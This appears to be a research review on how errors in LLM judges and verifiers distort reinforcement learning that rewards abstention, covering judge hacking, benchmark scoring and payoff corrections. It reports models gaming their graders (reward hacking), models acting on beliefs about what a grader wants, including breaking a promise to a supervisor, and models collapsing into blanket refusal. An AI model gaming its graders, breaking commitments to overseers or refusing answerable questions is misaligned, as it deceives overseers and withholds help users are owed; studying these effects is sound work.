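Zhou told the judge to solve each problem itself before scoring and to reject an answer when unsure. On a sample of 128 problems, the judge still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. That share fell to 1.2% when the judge had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the candidate's, and could accept only a match. The judge could see the candidate's answer in both cases.

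According to Zhou, seeing a proposed answer biases the judge towards it, even when the judge could have solved the problem itself. A judge that solves the problem before seeing the proposed answer accepts a wrong one only if it makes the same mistake, so its α can't exceed its own error rate, which was about 7% here. The new procedure also replaced a free verdict with a strict match, so the order of the steps may not explain the whole drop.

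A stricter version, in which the judge never saw the candidate's answer, also remained reliable when used as a training reward. It accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three repeats. The reward prevented the inflation but barely changed the model's accuracy in mathematics.

These results depend on a judge that can solve the problems. On programming tasks, Zhou had judges choose the best of 16 candidate programs and measured the gap between how often they passed their choice and how often it worked. Committing first reduced the gap from 0.38 to 0.23 for an 8-billion-parameter judge, but increased it from 0.59 to 0.64 for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge.

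On factual questions, the risk is that the model learns to abstain too often. A judge that can't answer a question correctly will settle on a wrong answer and reject the right one. If it can answer fewer than half of the questions in some category, training at t = 0.5 could teach the model to abstain on the whole category, as happened with former-state capitals in Yue and Vance's runs with strict judges. This effect could not appear on the grade-school problems because the judge solved 93% of them.

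### How far and how fast false positives rise

The outcome can vary between repeats of the same experiment. With Gemma-3-12B as both model and judge, Zhou found inflation in three of five repeats, where α rose from 0.54 to between 0.75 and 0.82. In the other two, the judge's pass rate didn't rise, so one run without inflation is poor evidence that a grader is safe to train on.

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) tracked α during GRPO training on grade-school mathematics for 12 pairings of a small model with a judge that had no reference answer. The table shows six judges paired with the same 0.5-billion-parameter model. "Late" means steps 101 to 150 for α and step 150 for accuracy.

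| Judge | α at start | α late | Accuracy at start | Accuracy late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.43 | 0.99 | 33% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.45 | 0.99 | 33% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.27 | 0.86 | 33% | 25% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.27 | 0.89 | 33% | 21% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.28 | 0.76 | 33% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.16 | 0.47 | 33% | 33% |

An audit before training would have given little warning, because three of these judges started with an α of 0.27 or 0.28 and ended between 0.76 and 0.89. Even the best judge would have ended up encouraging guesses. Wang set each judge's acceptance cut-off so that it initially accepted 80% of right answers. If the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge continued to accept 80% of right answers, its break-even confidence at t = 0.5 fell from 0.53 to 0.09.

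Most of the fooled judges accepted ordinary-looking solutions containing a mistake. In one example, every step is correct until the end, where the model adds 5, 8 and 28 and gets 31 instead of 41. A 1.5-billion-parameter model gained about 5 points of accuracy when its reward was based on the correct answer, while no judge produced a clear gain. The smaller model showed no clear gain even with correct rewards, so the judges alone don't explain its lack of progress.

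Wang tested whether the damage depends on the judge's own quality or on how far its ability exceeds the model's. Judges that were better at separating right from wrong answers before training were fooled less by the end, with a rank correlation of −0.69 across the 12 pairings. The results on speed are less clear. In two planned comparisons, the judge with the larger advantage over its model was fooled sooner, in one case 3.5 times as fast, which contradicts the idea that a larger advantage delays this. But 12 pairings were too few to separate the two explanations statistically, and only one judge was smaller than its model.

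The same pattern appears in much larger models. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model in the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Flash Lite as the judge. The reward kept rising while accuracy peaked at about 73% and then declined, and the judge's verdicts became less informative about correctness. This happened faster with an even weaker judge.

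Kenton and colleagues also trained a critic to argue against each solution, which kept the judge accurate for longer. Without a word limit, the critic learned to win almost every time by writing at length, so the judge came to reject nearly all solutions, including right ones. Exploitation can therefore raise β as well as α, and a reward from such a judge would favor answering "I don't know" to every question.

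Gupta and Joshi report that when researchers planted eight biases in judges, models exploited six of them after 68 to 478 training steps and never found the other two. They also cite evidence that some model judges accept replies with almost no content.

### Models that side with the grader

In the runs described so far, a model learned a particular kind of reply its grader accepted. A model might also learn to act on whatever it believes a grader wants. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using four versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points of a training run without safety training. They further trained copies of each version on invented documents. For one copy, the documents described a grader that prefers one coding style and company leaders who prefer another. For a second copy, they swapped the preferences.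 The difference between the copies' behaviour shows whose preference the model follows.

On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided with the grader more. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as those between users and company leaders. The researchers considered whether later versions were better at absorbing the documents, and concluded that this did not explain the trend.

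The next experiment used documents about honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by using it. A late version of the model broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finished tasks, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. The late version's 87% was close to its rate before it saw any documents, so most of the difference came from the belief that honesty would be rewarded.

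Training models to cheat on tests made their behaviour depend more on their beliefs about the grader. In one coding-style test, these beliefs shifted the behaviour of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b by 33 percentage points on average before the training and by 86 after it. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the shift grew from 2 to 15 points.

If this tendency extends to factual questions, a model could guess too often on subjects where no grader had rewarded its guesses, because it predicted that the grader would accept a confident answer. It could also abstain whenever it predicted that its answer would be checked. Højmark and colleagues tested coding and honesty tasks and did not measure abstention.

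### A reward that led a model to stop answering

A model that exploits a reward may give fewer answers rather than more. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions with a reward for citations, legal jargon and length. The reward did not depend on whether a reply was right, or whether it contained an answer at all. On 320 test questions, the share of replies with a properly stated answer fell from 90% to 11%, and overall accuracy from 50% to 7%.

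In Su's project, the layout could earn a point only if GPT-4o graded the reply as a correct answer. Here, a long reply with no answer earned as much as the same reply with one. Sahoo and Shenk present a proof that never committing to an answer is the best policy under such a reward. But their argument gives non-answers an advantage only over replies that are shorter or less lawyerly, not over answers that are equally long and ornate.

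The model also did not selectively withhold answers that were probably wrong. Its accuracy on the questions it still answered rose from 56% to 66%, but this is based on about 35 answers. On a smaller test set, it answered five questions and got one right.

The length limit, rather than a learned preference for not answering, may explain the missing answers. The model was supposed to put its answer at the end, but the program cut off every reply at 256 tokens (word fragments), and the reward kept increasing with length beyond that limit. Average length rose from 136 tokens early in training to about 250 in the second half, so many replies probably ended before they reached the answer. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they can't separate the two explanations. They trained the model only once, and suggest testing it again with a higher limit.

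## What projects that train abstention report about their graders

Yue and Vance deliberately varied the grader, but most teams that train models to say "I don't know" pick one grader and study the reward. Their papers are still useful because one team swapped its grader while keeping the rewards fixed, and several changed the points for abstaining. Those changes in points show how far the break-even confidence must move before a model behaves differently, and so how large a grading error must be to have the same effect.

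### The verifier comparison in TruthRL

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models on CRAG, a set of factual questions with up to 50 web pages for each. A right answer earned 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1, so t was 0.5. A language model graded each response against the reference answer. Training raised Llama-3.1-8B's share of right answers from 48.8% to 56.6% and its abstention rate from 7.7% to 24.0%, while wrong answers fell from 43.5% to 19.4%.

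In an appendix experiment, a simple rule-based verifier replaced the model judge. The trained model then answered 3.6% of questions wrong and had a truthfulness score (the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones) of −3.6. It therefore gave essentially no right answers and abstained on about 96% of questions.

Wei, Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to the model judge's ability to recognise partly correct answers and subtle errors. They give no error rates for either verifier and don't describe the rule, but one of their examples suggests what a rule might miss. Asked how many times the singer Lizzo has won the Grammy for Album of the Year, the model answered 0. The reference answer is a full sentence saying she has never won it. The judge accepted the model's answer, which a string match would have rejected.

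Before training, 52.9% of Llama's attempts were right, so even a low false negative rate could have made the average attempt score worse than abstaining. If the grader accepts no wrong answers, this happens once β exceeds 1 − t/p, which is about 5% here. String matching can produce a much higher false negative rate, as it did with the NQ-open key that led to blanket refusal in Yue and Vance's runs.

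But a β of 5% probably doesn't explain the collapse. Another model, Qwen2.5-3B, started almost at break-even under the model judge, with 45.1% right answers and 45.4% wrong ones. After training, it still answered 38.1% of questions correctly and abstained on 45.7%. The rule therefore probably rejected many more right answers than that, or rejected all the right answers to certain questions.

The second possibility is consistent with *KARL* (2026), which describes models collapsing into abstention early in training under the same three payoffs. The collapse comes mainly from groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions, where abstaining scores best. If a rule rejects every right answer to a question, a group that contains right answers is scored like one of these. But *KARL* also shows that the payoffs can produce a collapse without a change of grader, so the rule may not be the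 only cause in TruthRL.

The comparison can't separate the effects of false negatives and false positives either. Llama's average attempt would start at break-even with a β of 5% and an α of 0, a β of 14% and an α of 10%, or a β of 23% and an α of 20%. TruthRL's result is still good evidence that the choice of grader can matter more than the reward for abstaining.

### How abstention responds to its payment

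In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, with "I don't know" as a fifth option. A program checked the chosen letter, so nearly all grading errors would have come from mistakes in the answer key. They varied the reward for abstaining, as did Wei, Yang and colleagues on CRAG. With 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, a reward of a for abstaining sets the threshold t at (1 + a)/2.

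| Payment for abstaining | t | Llama-3.1-8B, CRAG | Granite 2B, medical | Qwen3 4B, medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 15.4% | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | – | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 24.0% | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | – | 100% | 41% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 33.7% | – | – |

The last three columns give abstention rates after training. Granite's rate jumped when t rose from 0.375 to 0.50. Before training, 48% of Granite's attempts were right, so this increase moved the threshold just above the model's average accuracy. Qwen3 was right on 71% of its attempts, above every threshold tested, and its abstention rose more gradually. Bottman and Oblomkov saw a similar jump in their mathematics runs. The medical test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little, but Granite's jump is far too large to be sampling error.

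These results allow a rough comparison between grading errors and changes in the reward for abstaining. When that reward is −0.25, a grader that rejects a quarter of right answers and accepts no wrong ones raises the break-even confidence from 0.375 to 0.50. Raising the reward to 0 shifts the break-even confidence by the same amount, and it increased Granite's abstention rate from 7% to 78% but Qwen3's only from 6.5% to 16%. When the reward is 0, a grader that accepts a fifth of wrong answers and rejects no right ones lowers the break-even confidence from 0.50 to 0.375. The audits covered earlier found errors of this size in several graders.

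Much smaller error rates can matter when t is close to the model's accuracy. At t = 0.5, an α of just 4% would bring Granite's average attempt to break-even. For Qwen3 at the same t, β would have to exceed 29% before its average attempt fell below break-even, so no single error rate separates safe graders from unsafe ones.

On CRAG, raising or lowering the reward for abstaining by half a point from 0 changed the abstention rate by only 9 or 10 percentage points. With an accurate grader, raising the reward by that much has the same effect on break-even confidence as keeping it at 0 with a grader that rejects a third of right answers. Lowering it has the same effect as a grader that accepts a third of wrong ones. But the change in abstention probably understates how much such errors would matter in TruthRL. Dividing by the group's standard deviation weakens the effect of the reward's size,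 while a wrong verdict still changes which replies training reinforces.

The extra answers on CRAG only partly fit the payoff rule. When the reward for abstaining fell from 0.5 to 0, the model attempted 9.7 more questions per 100 and got 6.1 more right. That is 63% of the extra attempts, within the predicted range of 50% to 75%. When the reward fell from 0 to −0.5, the model attempted 8.6 more but got only 1.1 more right, or 13%, below the predicted 25% to 50%. This is only a rough test because the figures are net differences between separately trained models.

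Jha and colleagues also trained Granite on open-ended mathematics, where it almost never abstained before training. With a reward of −0.25, it never abstained after training. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen replies that the model sometimes gives, so even with a very strict grader there would have been few abstentions to reinforce.

They then taught Granite to say "I don't know" on problems it had got wrong, before starting reinforcement learning. Abstention now rose from 26% at a reward of −0.6 for abstaining to 44% at −0.5 and 81% at −0.25. Moving from −0.6 to −0.5 raises the break-even confidence as much as a β of 20% would. On the medical questions, though, the same preparation left abstention between 4% and 8% at every reward from −0.5 to 0.1. The same model can thus respond strongly to the reward or hardly at all, depending on the questions and its earlier training.

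### Payments that change during training

Wu and colleagues wanted one model that would follow whatever threshold a user set, which they call behavioural calibration. For each training question, they drew a threshold t at random between 0 and 1, stated it in the prompt, and set the matching penalty. With an imperfect grader, every guess would have a higher expected score than abstaining when t is below α, which happens on a share α of these prompts. No answer would have a higher expected score than abstaining when t is above 1 − β, which happens on a share β.

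In preliminary runs on mathematics, the stated threshold had little effect on whether the model answered. The model also abstained too often at t = 0, where wrong answers carry no penalty. Wu and colleagues attribute this to noise from constantly changing thresholds. They didn't vary the grader in these runs, so excessive abstention alone does not show that a grader is too strict.

Their alternative has the model answer every question and state a confidence c, and a program later withholds answers with c below t. The reward is 2c − c² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one. If an imperfect grader accepts an answer with probability q, the average reward is 2cq − c², which is highest when c equals q. The model therefore learns to state the chance that the grader will accept its answer, and the cut-off shifts as it does for a model that abstains directly.

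Wu and colleagues tested this method on 100 hard mathematics problems with whole-number answers, which a program can check reliably. The chance that a right answer had a higher stated confidence than a wrong one rose from 0.72 to 0.90. This is strong evidence that models can learn to recognise their mistakes, but the experiment doesn't test how well the method tolerates a bad grader.

Some rewards for accurate confidence can also stop a model from answering. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), Qwen3-4B abstained on about 99% of mathematics problems after training with either the log loss or the Brier score, two standard measures of calibration. With a third reward, it abstained on 0.6%. A likely reason is that a model can easily earn a reward based only on accurate confidence by giving no answer and stating zero confidence.

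Pan and colleagues, whose method adjusts the incentive to abstain for each question, found that the size of the adjustment made little difference. The full adjustment beat no adjustment on the main abstention score in 17 of 31 datasets, a result that coin flips would match or exceed 36% of the time. On one set of questions about recent facts, accuracy was 54% with no adjustment, 37% at a strength of 0.3, 56% at 0.5 and 55% at 1. Such large swings between neighbouring settings look more like noise than a real effect. Each setting was run only once, for 20 training steps, so the effect of a moderate grading error could easily have gone unnoticed too.

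### A verifier that looks for contradictions

The grader in Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, has no reference answer. It compares a reply with web passages and gives 1 point if it finds no contradiction and 0 if it finds one. "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it earns as much as a right answer. This makes t equal to 1, and no answer can have a higher expected reward than abstaining, whatever the grader's error rates.

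The KL penalty preserves the answers by keeping the model close to its original behaviour. In the ideal solution, replies with equal rewards keep their original proportions. Suppose a model's replies to a question are 30% right, 60% wrong and 10% abstentions. If training removes the wrong answers, 75% of the remaining replies are right and 25% are abstentions. If the verifier also always rejects half of the right replies, abstentions rise to 40%. If it instead accepts a third of the wrong replies and rejects no right ones, abstentions fall to 17% and a third of all replies are wrong. False negatives therefore still favour abstaining and false positives still favour answering, even though t is 1.

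After training, Qwen3-8B abstained on 55.2% of questions in PopQA and 27.5% in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. On the questions it attempted, its PopQA accuracy was 40.2%, up from 22.3% before training, and its GPQA accuracy was 60.9%, up from 49.4%. The model mostly withheld wrong answers, since the share of all PopQA questions it answered correctly fell by only about 2 points. When it had to guess, it was as accurate as before.

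The verifier can accept a wrong reply because it lacks the evidence against it. Chen and colleagues collect up to ten web pages for each request before training, then use a keyword search to pick eight passages for each reply. They instruct the verifier to accept claims that the passages neither support nor contradict. A new false claim may concern something the pages don't cover, or the search may miss the passage that refutes it.

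The verifier can reject a right reply if a page is wrong or out of date, if a passage is about someone else with the same name, or if it misreads the passage. Long replies are more likely to be wrongly rejected, because a single supposed contradiction loses the whole point. If the verifier wrongly objected to 1% of true claims, independently, it would reject 26% of fully correct replies with 30 claims but only 1% of those with one claim. False positives become less likely as a reply contains more false claims. If the verifier missed 40% of false claims, it would accept 40% of replies with one false claim but only 6% of those with three. Short factual answers would therefore have a higher α and a lower β than long ones.

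Some of the trained models' behaviour fits this. Biographies shrank from an average of 30.0 claims to 13.6, while correct claims barely changed (8.8 to 8.6). That is mostly a real improvement, but a model trained with a weaker KL penalty began to give short, uninformative replies, which tripling the penalty's weight prevented. When the same verifier rated replies from 0 to 10, the model learned to exploit the verifier's bias towards certain styles. Chen and colleagues compare these designs by how the trained models behave, which doesn't measure the verifier's α or β.

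### Checks on the graders

Several of these projects checked their graders, but the checks rarely show whether the errors favor answering or abstaining. Wei, Yang and colleagues had three judges mark the same replies on CRAG. Training improved the truthfulness score by 31.9 points under their main judge and by 33.7 and 33.2 under the other two. The similar gains suggest that the model didn't learn to exploit mistakes peculiar to the main judge. The comparison had no human labels, so it can't rule out mistakes that all three judges share.

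Pan and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B as the judge in both training and testing. They cite another team's measurement of its accuracy against human labels, 82.3%. If this figure applied to right-or-wrong verdicts and half the answers were right, the break-even confidence at t = 0.5 could be from 0.23 (if all the errors were false positives) to 0.77 (if all were false negatives). Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's mistakes add noise to training but don't estimate how much.

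Gu and colleagues had five people read 200 replies that counted as abstentions on problems with missing information. Every reply pointed out what was missing. A reply that points out the gap and then answers anyway would also pass this check, so it doesn't rule out misgraded hedges. Gu and colleagues also compared their correctness judge with human experts and report high agreement.

*Abstain-R1* (2026) reports that its verifier, which checks the explanation a model gives after declining to answer, was strict compared with OpenAI's o4-mini on the mathematics data used in training. This strictness makes a good abstention less likely to earn its full reward, so it favours answering, unlike strictness in grading answers.

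## Benchmarks and released models seen from outside

Most developers do not publish the graders they train with, so outsiders can study only how the released models behave. Because a faulty grader moves the break-even confidence, one test is to find the confidence at which a model switches from abstaining to answering and compare it with the threshold in its instructions. This works only if the model applies a threshold to its confidence, and two studies from 2026 suggest that many models don't.

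### Models told the scoring rule

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* tested whether open models follow a scoring rule stated in the prompt. It used 1,000 short factual questions and four model families with 3 to 8 billion parameters, each at three stages of training. The prompt told the model to abstain if its chance of being correct was below t. An abstention earned t points, a right answer earned 1 and a wrong answer earned 0.

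Average abstention fell by 5.5 percentage points, to 19%, when the threshold t rose from 0.5 to 0.9, although a higher t should make a model abstain more. Adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention at t = 0.75 from 20% to 91%. The threshold still made almost no difference, with abstention at 93% for t = 0.5 and 92% for t = 0.9. Those rates leave little room for an increase, but four other open models had more room, abstaining on 38% to 66% of questions with the same line, and raising t increased their rates by at most 3.4 points.

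Decisions on single questions were also inconsistent. A model that declines a question at one threshold should not answer it at a higher one. Without the extra line, models did so on 13.5% of questions on average, and the released OLMo 3 7B did so on 40%.

The models might be poor at estimating how likely they are to be right. To check, the study showed each model one of its own answers with the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give that answer. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the average was 0.037. Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 did better, at 0.46 and 0.31, but this hardly carried over to their decisions on ordinary questions. Most of these models therefore have no stable switching point that could reveal the effect of a grader.

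Larger commercial models respond more to a stated threshold. The study cites a test in which Kalai and colleagues gave four leading 2025 models the SimpleQA questions with a stated threshold t. All four abstained more as t rose, but still scored below the 0 points that always abstaining would earn when a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. The last two columns show how many right answers per 100 questions the grader would have to mark wrong to account for the whole shortfall.

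| Model | Score at t = 0.75 | Score at t = 0.9 | Errors needed at 0.75 | Errors needed at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | −0.05 | −1.50 | 1.3 | 15.0 |
| Grok 4 | −0.17 | −1.19 | 4.3 | 11.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.20 | −1.01 | 5.0 | 10.1 |
| GPT-5 | −0.31 | −1.34 | 7.8 | 13.4 |

About 3% of SimpleQA's questions are faulty, and its original grader wrongly rejected about 1.6% of right answers. If the grader in this test was similar, its errors could explain Gemini 3 Pro's shortfall at t = 0.75, and perhaps Grok 4's. They are too rare to explain any of the shortfalls at t = 0.9, so these models did answer too often there.

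### Two findings that changed with the grader

An outside observer also needs a grader, and the grader's errors can look like errors in the model's decisions. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* repeated its main tests with a fixed text-matching rule instead of the language model that graded the replies, and two conclusions changed.

One test asked whether models answer more often when their stated confidence is above t than below it. When the language model graded the answers, the difference was 6.2 percentage points, which is small but detectable. The effect disappeared when the rule graded them, with a difference of −3.2 points.

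The other test measured over-refusal by comparing the questions a model declined with an equal number on which it gave the lowest probability of knowing the answer. With the language model as grader, the models' own choices withheld no more right answers than declining the low-probability questions would have. With the rule as grader, they withheld 17 more per 100 abstentions. The rule recognised so few abstentions that it produced a result for only four of the twelve models. On those same four, the excess with the language model as grader was just 0.2 per 100, so the difference came from the grader rather than the choice of models.

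The language-model grader's results are more credible because the rule agreed much less with human labels. But even the basic abstention rate can be uncertain. For the reasoning model RL-Zero General, the language-model grader counted 20% of replies as abstentions, while the rule counted 1%.

### Decisions that ignore stated confidence

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, compared models' decisions with the models' reported confidence. The questions ranged from grade-school mathematics to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and the stated penalty for a wrong answer went up to 100 points. Neither abstention nor stated confidence changed much as the penalty grew.

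On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, a model should answer only when it is at least 91% confident. GPT-5 nano reported an average confidence of 51%, yet only 19% of its decisions followed the payoff rule given its stated confidence. Gemini 3 Flash reported 89% on average, and 40% of its decisions followed the rule. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding made little difference.

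Errors in judging correctness can't explain this mismatch, because the comparison uses only the decision and the stated confidence. The scores, however, do depend on the judge, GPT-4o mini. When Wang and colleagues applied the payoff rule to the stated confidence afterwards, GPT-5 nano's score, adjusted for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.69 to almost 0. Gemini 3 Flash's rose only from −0.52 to −0.17, because the model was badly overconfident. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a stated percentage may also differ from whatever internal signal drives the decision.

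Models can also abstain too often. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* cites an experiment by Kumaran and colleagues in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when told to answer whenever its confidence was above 10%.

### Benchmarks that penalise wrong answers

Some public benchmarks now penalize wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. A right answer adds a point, a wrong answer subtracts one, and an abstention or a partly right answer counts as 0, so t is 0.5. The net score runs from −100 to 100. The prompt states that admitting ignorance is better than being wrong, but does not state the penalty.

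The grader was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview, which agreed with human grading more closely than three other models did. Jackson and colleagues give no error rates, so it isn't clear whether its mistakes favoured answering or abstaining. The scores barely varied across ten repeat runs, which rules out large random errors but not mistakes the grader makes every time.

The grading instructions themselves contain some of these errors. They require numbers to be right to the last significant figure, but accept "1.75" for a height of 1.73 metres. They count "100.2 million" as correct when the reference is 100 million, but "28.1 million" as only partly correct when the reference is 28 million. They mark "1.5" as wrong when the reference is version 1.5.0 of a software library. Their treatment of hedging is safer. An admission of not knowing followed by two suggested names, one of them right,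 counts as an abstention, so adding the names gains nothing.

At launch, only three of 36 models scored above 0. The best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8 with 36% of its answers right. If those counts were accurate, a grader that marked 7% of Opus's right answers wrong would have put Opus below a model that always abstained.

Artificial Analysis (2026), the company behind the benchmark, released version 1.1 in October 2026. It removed questions that were public or had become too easy, and revised ambiguous or faulty ones. The new set has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. The company's tests for decision models, which choose between given options, include an adapted version of AA-Omniscience. Artificial Analysis says they also include multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam with an option to decline. Grading errors in these tests should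 come almost entirely from the answer key, as with Jha and colleagues' medical questions.

SimpleQA Verified uses an F-score with no fixed penalty for wrong answers, which leaves more room for guessing. Haas and colleagues reported an F-score of 55.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the final 1,000 questions. At that level, any guess with more than about a 28% chance of being right raises the expected score.

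### How grading errors change a net score

Scores have risen sharply since 2025. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with a net score (the percentage of replies that were right minus the percentage that were wrong) of 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, but its net score implies that about 22% of its replies were wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon ranks higher because it guesses much less. Its net score and its hallucination rate of 11% (the share of wrong answers among all replies that were not right) imply that about 59% of its replies were right and 5% were wrong.

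On this scale, an answer that moves from right to wrong, or the reverse, changes the total by two points. If R and W are the percentages of replies that are truly right and wrong, a grader with error rates α and β changes the net score by

2(αW − βR).

The table applies this to the two models, treating the published counts as the true ones.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Neither | Net score | Net with α = 5% | Net with β = 5% |
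|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 36 | 54 | 54.5 | 48.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 46 | 48.2 | 39.2 |

False negatives matter more than false positives here because both models are right far more often than wrong. Their ranking is safe as long as the grader has the same error rates for both models, since α would have to reach about 24% for Fable 5.1 to catch up.

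Errors that affect one model more than another are a greater risk to the ranking. If the grader rejected 1.5% of Fable 5.1's right answers but none of Opus 5.5's, correcting this would close the two-point gap between them. On an earlier leaderboard from Artificial Analysis, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 44 to 43, and a difference of 0.75% would have been enough to account for the gap. Such differences are plausible, since Kamalov and colleagues found a difference of 5 percentage points caused by wording alone. A small lead on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model is better at deciding when to answer.

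The scoring rule can also discourage answering when the grader is perfect. The company's overall Intelligence Index gives a weight of 10% to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to 1 minus the hallucination rate, so the threshold for answering differs between models. A model with 40 right answers, 20 wrong ones and 40 abstentions gains from one more answer only if that answer has more than about a 54% chance of being right.

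With Fable 5.1's figures, however, replacing an abstention with a right answer adds 0.10 points for accuracy but loses about 0.11 for hallucination, because the same wrong answers are then a larger share of the replies that weren't right. Replacing it with a wrong answer would lose 0.16 points. A model with these figures would therefore lower its score slightly by answering another question, even if it were certain to be right.

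### Other causes of guessing and refusal

Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, separates three influences on abstention: the reward during training, the benchmarks developers use to select models for release, and their product decisions at deployment. Outsiders see only the combined result, so a released model that guesses or refuses too often is not evidence of a faulty training grader.

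An instruction can greatly change how often a model answers, even when its training stays the same. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) asked models obscure factual questions with and without an instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain. The instruction cut the share of questions that GPT-5 mini answered from 97% to 29%, and the model withheld more than half of the answers it would have got right. With the instruction, Llama-3-8B answered almost none of the questions, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite still answered 70%.

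Small differences in prompt wording also affect how often models abstain. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, models at t = 0.75 abstained on average 9% of the time when the prompt also asked for a reply of a few words, and 24% when it stated the same rule as a point penalty. They abstained 55% of the time when the prompt gave no threshold and simply allowed them to say "I don't know".

Developers release some open models at several stages of training, so abstention can be compared across stages. At t = 0.75, OLMo 3 abstained on 48% of questions after learning from example replies, 70% after training on preferences between replies, and 70% after a final stage of reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards. Tulu 3 abstained on 5%, 6% and 5% after the same stages. Almost all of the final gap between the two models was present before the reinforcement learning stage, so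 errors by the automatic checkers can explain very little of it. Mistakes in the preference data could still have contributed to OLMo 3's rise from 48% to 70%.

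## Remedies and how they were tested

A developer can change the payoffs to offset a grader's errors, improve the grader, let it withhold verdicts when its confidence is low, or monitor training for damage. Researchers have tried each of these, but almost always without giving the model a payoff for abstaining.

### Correcting the payoffs

Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention a, so the required confidence t equals a. Let r be the grader's verdict, 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. On average, r is 1 − β for a right answer and α for a wrong one. Subtracting α brings these averages to J and 0, and dividing by J brings them to 1 and 0, as under a perfect grader. The corrected reward for an answer is therefore

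(r − α)/J.

With the lenient grader used earlier (α = 0.20, β = 0.05, J = 0.75), the corrected reward is 1.07 for an accepted answer and −0.27 for a rejected one. The developer can create the same incentive by leaving the answer rewards uncorrected and changing the reward for abstaining from a to α + Ja. This works because, under the corrected reward, answering beats abstaining when (q − α)/J > a, which is the same as q > α + Ja. For a = 0.5, the new abstention reward is 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.575, which returns the break-even confidence from 0.40 to 0.50.

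The correction has no effect in a GRPO group that contains only answers, because subtracting the group's average removes the shared −α/J and dividing by the standard deviation removes the factor 1/J. It does have an effect if the group also contains abstentions, because it changes the answers' rewards while the abstentions still receive a. For example, a group might contain two right answers, three wrong ones and three abstentions, worth 1, 0 and 0.5 respectively. Under the lenient grader, the answers average 0.5 before the correction, the same as abstaining. After the correction, their average is 0.4, which is its true value, so training favours abstaining. If a program also applied the formula to the abstentions, the correction would again have no effect.

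Dividing by the standard deviation can also undo the correction when answers are rare, because it removes the effect of the payoffs' size. The break-even confidence then goes back to 0.40. A developer who corrects the payoffs should therefore leave out the division.

### When the estimated error rates are wrong

The correction is only as good as the estimates of α and β. If the estimates exceed the true rates by e and f respectively, the break-even confidence becomes

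p* = t + ((1 − t)e − tf)/J.

At t = 0.5, estimating the lenient grader's α as 0.10 instead of 0.20, or its β as 0.15 instead of 0.05, lowers p* to 0.43. At stricter thresholds, errors in β shift p* more than errors in α. At t = 0.9, underestimating β by 5 percentage points raises p* to 0.96, while underestimating α by the same amount lowers it only to 0.89. Either error shifts p* more when J is small.

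Estimates also go out of date. If training raises α from 0.20 to 0.40 and the score for abstaining stays at 0.575, p* falls to 0.32. Once α passes 0.575, every guess has a higher expected score than abstaining.

### Tests of the corrections

El Mansouri and colleagues set aside a fifth of their training problems to estimate each reward model's error rates, then trained two small models with the corrected reward. On grade-school mathematics, Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy rose from 52.5% to 59.2% with AceMath-7B-RM as the grader. The other three pairings of model and grader gained between 2.3 and 4.5 points. On programming problems, the gains were 0.1 and 1.5 points.

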